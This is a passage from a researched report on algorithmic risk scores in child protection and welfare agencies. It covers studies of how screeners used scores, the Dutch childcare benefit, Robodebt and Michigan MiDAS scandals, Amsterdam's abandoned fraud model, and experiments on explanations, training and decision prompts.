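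The paper also estimates what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the tool, following the scores alone would have done no better than letting workers see the scores and decide for themselves. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

The findings need repeating before other counties rely on them. The two main p-values are close to the conventional limit of 0.05, and none of the six kinds of visit shows a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers registered the hospital outcomes in advance but not this way of combining them. They detected no effect on removals or new reports, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

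Claims about race deserve even more caution. Among Black children with below-average risk, teams carried out far fewer investigations when they could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children. Earlier versions of the paper also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool had narrowed differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others. The authors traced that result to a problem with a software command and now report that the reductions cannot be distinguished from zero.

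### Scores in the morning, none in the afternoon

A large county in the western United States introduced a risk-scoring tool in December 2021. Each screening team had an hour to discuss up to four reports. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to study the tool's effect.

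One study concluded that access to risk scores led child protection teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive form of assessment. In the analysis with the most controls, the share of low- and medium-risk reports investigated was about nine percentage points lower when teams used the tool. Decisions on high-risk reports did not change. The effects weakened over time even though teams consulted the tool more often, so how often teams consult a score is a poor measure of how much it influences their decisions.

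The design is much weaker than a randomised trial. The paper describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the launch, but also states that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. The meetings also differed in other ways. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was about the same. That difference is in the opposite direction to the claimed effect, which appears only after statistical adjustment.

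The results for children are even harder to interpret. In one table, the rate of new reports within two years was lower when teams used the score, but in another it was higher, at 56% compared with 51%. Removals within 75 days were also more common when teams used the score, at 0.36% of cases compared with 0.13%, but these percentages represent only about 16 and 10 children. Team leaders chose when to consult the score and may have done so more often in worrying cases, so the tool may not have caused any of these differences.

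Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that removals may have increased because teams were finding the most serious cases more accurately. The increase could equally mean that the county removed more children who might have stayed safely at home. Vaithianathan's research centre builds such tools, which is another reason to want an independent study with better records.

### Altering the inputs

Workers who disagree with an algorithm's result can sometimes change the information it uses. Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years studying an American child welfare agency where caseworkers rated the needs of children in foster care. An algorithm used those ratings to help set payments to foster parents. Some caseworkers overstated children's needs so that foster parents would receive more money.

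This tool assessed needs and did not predict risk, but caseworkers could be tempted to change their answers to get a different result, as they could with some risk scores. They knew roughly how their answers affected the result. They also had a reason to change it, because good foster parents are scarce and a higher payment could persuade them to keep a child who might otherwise have to move again.

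These changes were in effect hidden overrides, like those possible in the two Spanish tools. The false ratings also remain in the child's file, where a later caseworker may take them as evidence of serious problems. If the agency uses its records to build a new tool, the false ratings will also shape its formula.

Allegheny County hid the AFST's weights from its screeners to prevent them from manipulating scores. In Colorado, the scores came mostly from existing records, so teams had few answers to alter. A tool that draws its data directly from databases is harder to manipulate, but its users may also find it harder to correct a false entry.

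### Why the results differ

The four counties used similar formulas, so the differences in how workers responded are more likely to come from what the tools added, when teams saw the score, and what local rules required.

| County | When workers saw the score | Rule for high scores | Main change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | While screening the call | A supervisor had to approve closing the report | More investigations of high-scoring families |
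| Douglas | After the team's first discussion | None | Two decisions changed in the recorded meetings |
| The trial county in Colorado | After reading the report, before the main discussion | None | Better choices, but no more investigations of high-scoring children |
| The western county | During morning meetings | None | Fewer investigations of lower-risk reports, with the effect fading |

Only Allegheny County had an approval rule that made it harder to close a high-scoring report. It was also the only county where investigations of high-scoring families clearly increased, and researchers found a slight automation bias there. The rule could explain both findings, since it discourages overrides whether or not they are correct. But the AFST also drew on jail and behavioural health records, so it may have given screeners more new information than the Colorado tools did. With only four counties,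 nobody can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the data.

Timing may explain part of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. In Douglas County, caseworkers had already stated a view before they saw the score, and they defended that view. In the trial county, teams saw the score before their main discussion and could use it to decide what to discuss. An early score can also anchor the discussion, but the trial found no sign that teams copied it.

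The studies also measured different things. The transcripts record whether people openly changed their minds, while the trial counted injuries. A score could lead a team to ask a better question about custody without anyone mentioning the score. The benefits may also depend on a small number of cases. The trial found about 20 fewer children with extreme levels of harm among the roughly 2,300 in the group with scores. That is fewer than one in 100, so an observer who watched 207 discussions could easily conclude that such a tool did almost nothing.

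Local practice can matter even within one state. Haim and Vaithianathan describe research by Parker and colleagues on tools that agencies used after opening an investigation. Investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities fell in other counties in the same state. A county therefore cannot assume that a similar tool will produce the results another county reported.

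Even within one county, results may not hold after the tool changes. When Allegheny's tool displayed wrong scores, screeners saw the scores as numbers. For high-risk and low-risk families, the tool now replaces the number with a label and a preselected decision. Screeners can still read the records that helped earlier screeners, but the label does not show whether a family scored 18 or 20, and screeners may have less reason to check the records when the software has already selected a decision.

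## How benefit agencies let automated flags stand as decisions

The child protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado could compare a score with the caller's allegation before the agency acted against the family. Benefit agencies have sometimes acted first, withholding or reclaiming money when software flagged a claim and leaving the claimant to prove that nothing was wrong. Official inquiries and court rulings on schemes in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan show that the staff between the software and the claimant could often check very little.

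### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Toeslagen, an office of the Dutch tax authority, paid benefits towards rent and childcare. From April 2013 to November 2019 it used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should examine before the next monthly payment. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the software looked for features that were more common in earlier applications with errors, and gave each application a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

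Staff received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to handle, so the score needed for review rose whenever the office was short of reviewers. In November 2019 the office stopped using the model because it needed those reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

The reviewers did not know why the model had selected an application or what score it had given. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) likewise reports that civil servants could not see what information a score was based on.

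Reviewers saw neither the risk score nor the reasons for it, so they could not object to those reasons. There is a reasonable case for hiding the score alone, since reviewers cannot anchor on a number they never see. The model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor until October 2018 for childcare benefit and April 2019 for rent benefit. The Dutch data protection authority later called this use of nationality discriminatory. A reviewer could not tell that it had contributed to a particular family's selection for review. Reviewers also could not go straight to a doubtful fact, such as a long distance between home and nursery, and settle it with a phone call.

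Reviewers checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. If the documents did not arrive, or the office failed to record them properly, the applicant wrongly lost money. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment during the review. People already receiving a benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

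According to Amnesty International, the rules were so strict that a family could have to repay a large sum at once because of a missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parents' share of the fees. The tax authority often refused to tell parents which evidence it thought was missing. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud checks, which gave it a reason to pursue people whether or not the accusations were correct. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and the affair brought down the government in 2021.

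The model sent nearly 93,000 applications for review, and reviewers lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them, according to the official study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). That percentage is not the model's hit rate, because it measures how often a strict review ended in a correction, and some corrections were due to lost paperwork. The office also used reviewed applications as examples when it updated the model, so cutting one family's benefit over a mislaid document could have raised the scores of similar families.

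The study compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that the office had chosen for checking in other ways, and found no sign that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly. In the childcare sample, 221 applicants whom the model had selected did not fully answer a request for information. Unless the office sent a reminder, its next step was to cut or stop the benefit. It sent reminders to 71 of the 221 (32%), compared with 14 of 197 (7%) in the other group.

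The office's own staff examined the files, supervised by two outside professors, and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. Still, the childcare figures are fair evidence that reviewers did not treat the files the model selected more harshly than others. But even if every review is equally harsh, groups that are reviewed more often suffer more harm. People without Dutch nationality, people without a partner and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores.

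The model probably accounts for only part of the affair. It selected more than 80,000 people, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims, far fewer than the tens of thousands of parents accused.

### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule to calculate a debt, rather than a risk score to estimate how likely it was that someone had been overpaid. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator APRA's summary of the public inquiry.

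The department compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match, the software could use income averaging, which divides the annual income evenly across the year and treats the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $150 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each and claiming nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. She receives 13 × $600 = $7,800 and is entitled to all of it.

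Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by ($1,000 − $150) ÷ 2 = $425. For the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, her debt under the rule is 13 × $425 = $5,525.

Every figure in this calculation is correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount all year is wrong. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

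A caseworker could have used a few payslips to show that the woman's debt was false, which makes a Robodebt claim much easier to check than a forecast of reoffending. But the scheme had largely removed caseworkers from the process. Staff had previously looked into mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and the department could use their averaged income if they did not.

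Without the staff inquiry, the department could pursue many more debts, and ministers wanted the savings. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "the unreality of its projected savings" and compares those savings with the costs of running the scheme, paying experts to try to repair it, holding inquiries, settling a class action and cancelling debts.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the department kept raising debts based on income averages alone until November 2019.

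### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged people's wages, and it went further by using software to accuse them of fraud. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. A 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how a mismatch in the records could lead to a deduction from someone's pay.

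MiDAS flagged a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and a claim for benefits. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Under its rules, the agency treated claimants who missed the deadline as having deliberately deceived it. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not determine intent, which is what separates fraud from error.

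MiDAS next sent a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If claimants did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed. Some notices went to old addresses, and others to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits.

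Staff could do most of these steps instead of the computer, but they had to apply the same "logic trees", fixed rules that turned an answer or a missed deadline into a finding of fraud. Anyone who followed these rules would reach the same result as the software.

Khadija Cole's case shows how the agency could present an average as a record of weekly earnings. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from April to June 2014, which suggests that it had divided a total by the number of weeks. It demanded $362 for each of 13 weeks, $4,706 in all, and added a penalty four times as large. Cole said that she never received the questionnaires. She later admitted fraud in an agreement made during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that she owed nothing.

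### How many of the findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of its automatic findings, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later finished reviewing the cases in which nobody had appealed and published lower figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

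| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

These are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims. The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer may often have correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, and the penalty was for fraud.

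In early 2016, Michigan's state auditor put the error rate for fraud findings at 92%, because only 8% of appeals ended with the finding upheld (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). People with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate in cases that were not appealed.

The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that investigators handled. Investigators may have helped, but the agency did not explain how it chose which cases to refer to them, and those cases may have been stronger from the start. A reversal rate of 44% is also terrible for findings that had supposedly received individual attention.

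Wage averaging explains much of why flags stood even when staff were involved. Partway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 fraud findings that involved staff. In 72% of these, it had originally spread wages evenly over a three-month period, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator has no reason to reject an average that the agency accepts as evidence of weekly work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

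### What the staff cuts explain

The agency laid off about a third of its workforce a year before MiDAS arrived. Bridge Michigan describes the software as having essentially replaced those workers, but the Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) attributes the layoffs to a drop in federal funding as caseloads halved after the recession. The agency had about 1,200 workers and planned to dismiss 179 temporary employees and up to 225 permanent ones. It had hired more than 175 of the temporary workers in early 2009 to handle the surge in claims, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012).

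The state had signed the software contract in August 2011, so managers may already have expected to need fewer people. But these accounts do not establish that MiDAS caused the layoffs, or that the layoffs caused the false accusations. The layoffs left fewer staff to contact employers and claimants, but more staff would have made little difference as long as they had to apply the same rules.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on a discrepancy identified by computer. But flags could still hold up payments before anyone reviewed them. Bridge Michigan reported that when claims surged early in the pandemic in 2020, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, freezing payments for weeks or months. Even at 15 minutes each, checking 540,000 claims would take 135,000 hours, so an agency that withholds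 payment until a claim is reviewed depends on staff time it may not have.

### Amsterdam tests a fraud score and drops it

Amsterdam took a different approach with Smart Check, a tool that scored new welfare applications. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to treat vulnerable groups fairly and do better than its caseworkers.

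*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on code and test results that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, but not gender, nationality or ethnic background. Its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. They knew some of the 15 facts could stand in for nationality or ethnic background, so they tested for this.

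Before the launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the first model depended heavily on which measure was used.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
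| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the middle row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the one in the bottom row, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Choosing between these measures is a policy decision, as is choosing a threshold.

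To correct the imbalance, the developers reweighted the past cases used to train the model. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of applicants with Western nationalities and less to those of other applicants. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. In a new test, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

The city then used the revised model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. According to the City of Amsterdam, an enforcement employee checked the applications the model flagged. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose instead of falling, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem hardly changed. The city announced in late November 2023 it was shelving the project.

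Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases used to build the model had deserved investigation, but the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people receiving benefits. A model built on those cases will tend to overpredict problems among ordinary applicants. Because problems are much rarer in that group, a larger share of the model's flags will also be wrong, as in the earlier example of a rare event.

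The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has explained. The three-month pilot may also have been too short to measure differences between groups reliably. Because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could no longer compare the two. Earlier tests had shown that the caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

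Even so, the city's investigators checked how often the flags were wrong, and its managers acted on the findings. Toeslagen had also evaluated its model, but those evaluations covered the technology, the handling of cases and the proceeds. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that Toeslagen did not reflect enough on the model's purpose or its overall results.

Other agencies have tested less than Amsterdam did. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam used a model to rank every benefit recipient and referred people in the top 10% for investigation. The model used 315 facts, including language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city suspended the model in 2021 and told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

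In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Who was in a position to object

The students in the flight simulator failed to act on a reliable gauge in front of them, but few front-line staff in the three failed schemes had comparable information. The Dutch reviewers had no score to defer to, and many of the Australian and Michigan decisions involved no official, so training in how to read a risk score would have helped hardly any of those staff.

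Michigan's staff had used their judgement before MiDAS. CSG, a company advising the agency on the project, urged it to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed, and that a manager approve any departure from it, but the agency automated the findings without that review. The review might have been a weak safeguard anyway, since examiners would have needed approval only when they disagreed with the computer, making it easier to agree.

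Other Michigan employees dealt with the consequences but had no authority over them. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she lacked the power to stop collection. When people called her unit with questions about the finding itself, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. These details come from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

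Senior officials, who had both information and authority, made the clearer errors of judgement. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell whether he had warned Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director, or her predecessor, or both. Moffet-Massey switched off the automatic findings after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. But when the US Department of Labor objected a few weeks later that an automated system may not make such findings, she disputed that federal rules forbade it.

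Australian officials were also warned. In November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal journal LSJ. The inquiry found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time, but a January 2015 brief to that department's minister said the law might need to change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In a passage reprinted by the Tasmanian Times (2023), the inquiry said it was struck by how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

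In the Netherlands, the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality factor in 2013, the year the model came into use. After hearing the office's explanation, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but said they could still have a discriminatory effect. The office kept the factor for another five years.

The missing reminder letters are the closest thing in the Dutch records to a failure by front-line staff. Reviewers could send a reminder and sometimes did. The official study recorded what they did in each file but not why, so it cannot show whether those who sent no reminder were careless, short of time or following instructions.

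## Whether training, explanations and changes to the screen help

Judges, probation workers and call screeners see a score, unlike the Dutch benefit reviewers. Researchers have tried several ways to help such users notice when the score is wrong. Most experiments recruited volunteers online, often for tasks unrelated to crime or child protection.

### What people add to an algorithm

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an algorithm did alone and the two did together. The results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with an algorithm did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the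 algorithm (g = −0.23).

When people did better than the algorithm, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the algorithm was better, adding a person made the results worse than the algorithm's own (−0.54). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the algorithm with 73% and the two together with 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the algorithm 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

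Forecasting reoffending is probably closer to the hotel reviews, because New York's bail judges predicted worse than an algorithm. In Wisconsin, however, the PSA's recommendations would have led to more errors than human decisions did. The averages cover very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide to any one office. Across all 106 experiments, neither explanations nor a display of the algorithm's confidence made a significant difference.

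A newer analysis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern (0.53 and −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That would overturn the 2024 result if it applied to risk scores, but the newer analysis excluded simple predictive models, which include most risk tools. The finding is also exploratory, because experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 2024 analysis is therefore the better guide to risk scores.

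Changing the screen can't help much if the user has no information that the tool lacks. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) statistically combined COMPAS scores with the forecasts of Dressel and Farid's volunteers. The volunteers and COMPAS often disagreed, but no combination predicted significantly better. An official who has heard a caller's allegation or visited a family has more to contribute than these volunteers, who had read only short descriptions.

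### Training

Training can teach officials either general statistics, such as what a base rate is, or the known blind spots of a particular tool. In the most relevant experiment, online volunteers got quick, low-stakes practice at screening child maltreatment reports with a tool's help. By the end, the volunteers disagreed with the tool in much the same pattern as experienced workers. They also drew on the written account of each case when explaining their decisions.

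This is encouraging because the details of a case are what an official can add to a score. But people who disagree with the score in the same places as experienced workers may still be wrong, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of real work.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which concerns cancer diagnosis, offers a reason to expect training to help. A learner who starts with a more accurate picture of the task should be better able to evaluate each prediction. Trainee doctors can usually find out from a laboratory which diagnosis was right, but trainee probation workers would have to practise on old cases whose outcomes the agency already knows.

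Other evidence suggests that instruction alone has limits. Pilots shut down an engine after a false warning even though experimenters had reminded them of the other signs of fire. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which prompting doctors as they made a decision improved their diagnoses more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

Training on blind spots is cheap and has a clearer purpose than a general statistics course, because it can teach workers which scores to distrust, such as OxRec's for clients with psychosis. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how researchers began designing training materials with workers in Allegheny County, who had learned little about the AFST. The researchers planned to decide with the workers what the training should achieve and how to measure it, which agencies rarely do.

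### Explanations that list influential facts

An explanation of a risk score typically lists the facts that raised or lowered it most. It is meant to help users spot a bad reason and reject the score. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose cases on which the algorithm was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

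On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the algorithm 84%. People who saw the algorithm's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the algorithm, they were right 88% of the time. Adding the highlighting made no significant difference in any of the three tasks.

This average combines gains in accuracy when the algorithm was right with losses when it was wrong, because explanations tended to make people accept its answer either way. The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the algorithm was wrong. People may have recognised the algorithm's mistakes more easily there because most could judge the reviews correctly without help, an advantage judges don't have when they read a forecast of reoffending.

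The researchers also tried an explanation that included arguments for a second answer when the algorithm was unsure. People then agreed with the algorithm less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Users' opinions are a poor test of an explanation. On the law school questions, 63% of people who received these adaptive explanations found the algorithm's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. *Sibyl* (2021) examined how usable machine-learning scores are for working child welfare screeners, but a screener can find a display easy to use and still accept its mistakes.

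Explanations seem most useful to officials for finding false entries, but these experiments did not test that use. A judge who sees that a pending charge added 3 points can ask whether the prosecutor has dropped it. The PSA report already lists the results for its nine factors, so courts could test this use by checking how often judges or lawyers correct one of those results.

### Simpler formulas

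A short formula with visible weights should be easier to question than a long or hidden one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 online participants used a formula's predictions to help them estimate the prices of New York flats. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some participants could see its weights, but its predictions were the same for everyone.

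People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by copying it.

Visible weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing how unusual the flat was.

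The researchers checked this by adding a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People's estimates improved, and the harm from visible weights largely disappeared. A risk tool could give a similar warning when a person differs greatly from the people whose records were used to build it. But the researchers had chosen flats they knew the formula would overprice. An agency would know only that a combination was rare, and some rare combinations get accurate scores.

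The experiments do not support keeping formulas secret, because publishing a formula can help an auditor find its faults even if the same numbers distract a judge during a hearing. The researchers could design misleading flats because they could see the weights.

### Frequencies and uncertainty instead of bands

Users who see only a label such as "high risk" have to guess how often the event happens. In the earlier example of a rare event, the screen could show the frequency: of every 100 people with this flag, about 12 have the event and 88 do not. A judge would then not need to combine a base rate with two error rates, the calculation that could lead to an answer of 73%.

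This arithmetic is a good reason to expect frequencies to help, but only if users pay attention to them. Douglas County's teams had percentages on their screen but discussed only the score. A frequency also cannot reveal a software fault such as OxRec's swapped formulas.

The evidence for showing uncertainty is no better. In one version of the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the screen showed the algorithm's confidence whenever it was low. People who saw this did no better than people who saw only an explanation. Neither that experiment nor the one on beer reviews tested showing a range instead of a single percentage.

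Court evidence does show that the wording around a score can change decisions, as Albright found in Kentucky, but not that it improves them.

### Prompts that make people think

Buçinca and colleagues also tested three ways of discouraging people from quickly agreeing with an algorithm. They analysed answers from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated algorithm identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

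| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No algorithm | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but these people still did much worse on those cases than people with no algorithm. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, the share of correct answers fell from about 72% to about 67% when the suggestion was right.

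This is the central difficulty with any measure that makes people more sceptical. If a share w of the scores is wrong, and the measure adds a percentage points of accuracy on wrong scores but costs b points on right ones, the overall change is:

a × w − b × (1 − w)

Here the change in accuracy is 19 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.75, a gain of about one point. If the interruption had the same effects with a tool that was wrong only 10% of the time, accuracy would fall by 2.6 points. With the invented court tool, whose flags are wrong 60% of the time, accuracy on the flagged cases would rise by 9.4 points. An agency would therefore do better to interrupt users at the scores most likely to be wrong than at every score. It might also accept lower overall accuracy if following a wrong score does more harm than rejecting a right one, for example when following it leads to needless detention.

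Interrupting users with a 30-second wait would add only about eight hours across 1,000 cases. Users may resist the interruptions, however, since participants found the interrupted versions more complex. Participants who trusted or liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an agency that chose a screen based on staff preference could easily pick the one that encourages mistakes.

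The benefit also varied between people. When the algorithm was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly on the full answer, which included choosing a replacement ingredient.

Later work has moved towards generative AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies such prompts to AI-assisted writing. It also notes, from earlier research, that too much disruption can tire users and make their work worse. A probation worker who must answer the same reflective question 40 times a week may soon start pasting in the same reply.

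### Judging before seeing the score

Asking officials to record their own judgement first is meant to stop them anchoring on the risk score. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw a recommendation only after deciding without help. In their own experiment, however, deciding first worked no better than having to wait for the recommendation or click to see it.

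The housing experiments provide some support for having people make their own estimates first. In one, about 1,000 people priced all 12 flats before learning that they would see a model. Seeing the model's weights then no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This experiment had no group that skipped the first estimate, so something else may have caused the improvement.

Recording each official's judgement before they see the score also lets an agency measure how much the score influences that official. The Dutch probation services could have used this method to learn how often OxRec changed workers' minds, which their agreement rate did not show.

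The first judgement may not be fully independent, though. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had already used the simple, visible formula made first estimates closer to its next prediction, even before seeing that prediction. They had apparently learned the formula's weights. A judge who has used the PSA for years could also start with a view strongly shaped by it.

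People may also defend a view once they have stated it, as Douglas County's caseworkers did. They had argued for a decision in front of colleagues, which probably made it harder to abandon than a number typed privately into a form. An agency could reduce this pressure by having each person record an estimate privately before the discussion, but it would need to test whether people then used the score better.

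### Feedback on outcomes

Feedback tells officials whether their forecasts came true. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and also found that volunteers did about as well as the algorithms. The algorithms did better on three other datasets.

Feedback may mainly teach people how rare an event is, in which case telling them the base rate might achieve the same result sooner. Yale Scientific reports that volunteers consistently overestimated the risk of violent reoffending. Those who received feedback lowered their forecasts to match its true frequency, while those who did not were wrong 40% of the time. Always predicting "no" would have been wrong in about 11% of cases.

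Explanations made volunteers who judged beer reviews more likely to accept the algorithm's errors, even though they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Real officials would also wait up to two years for an outcome, and would never learn what the people they detained would have done if released. Practising on closed cases would remove the wait, but the records would still lack that information.

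### Planting wrong scores

An agency could plant some wrong scores and see whether officials catch them. This would give officials a reason to keep checking and let the agency estimate how many errors its staff notice, which it can't do from agreement rates. The flight simulator experiments used wrong prompts to measure automation bias, but they did not test whether planting errors regularly makes people more alert.

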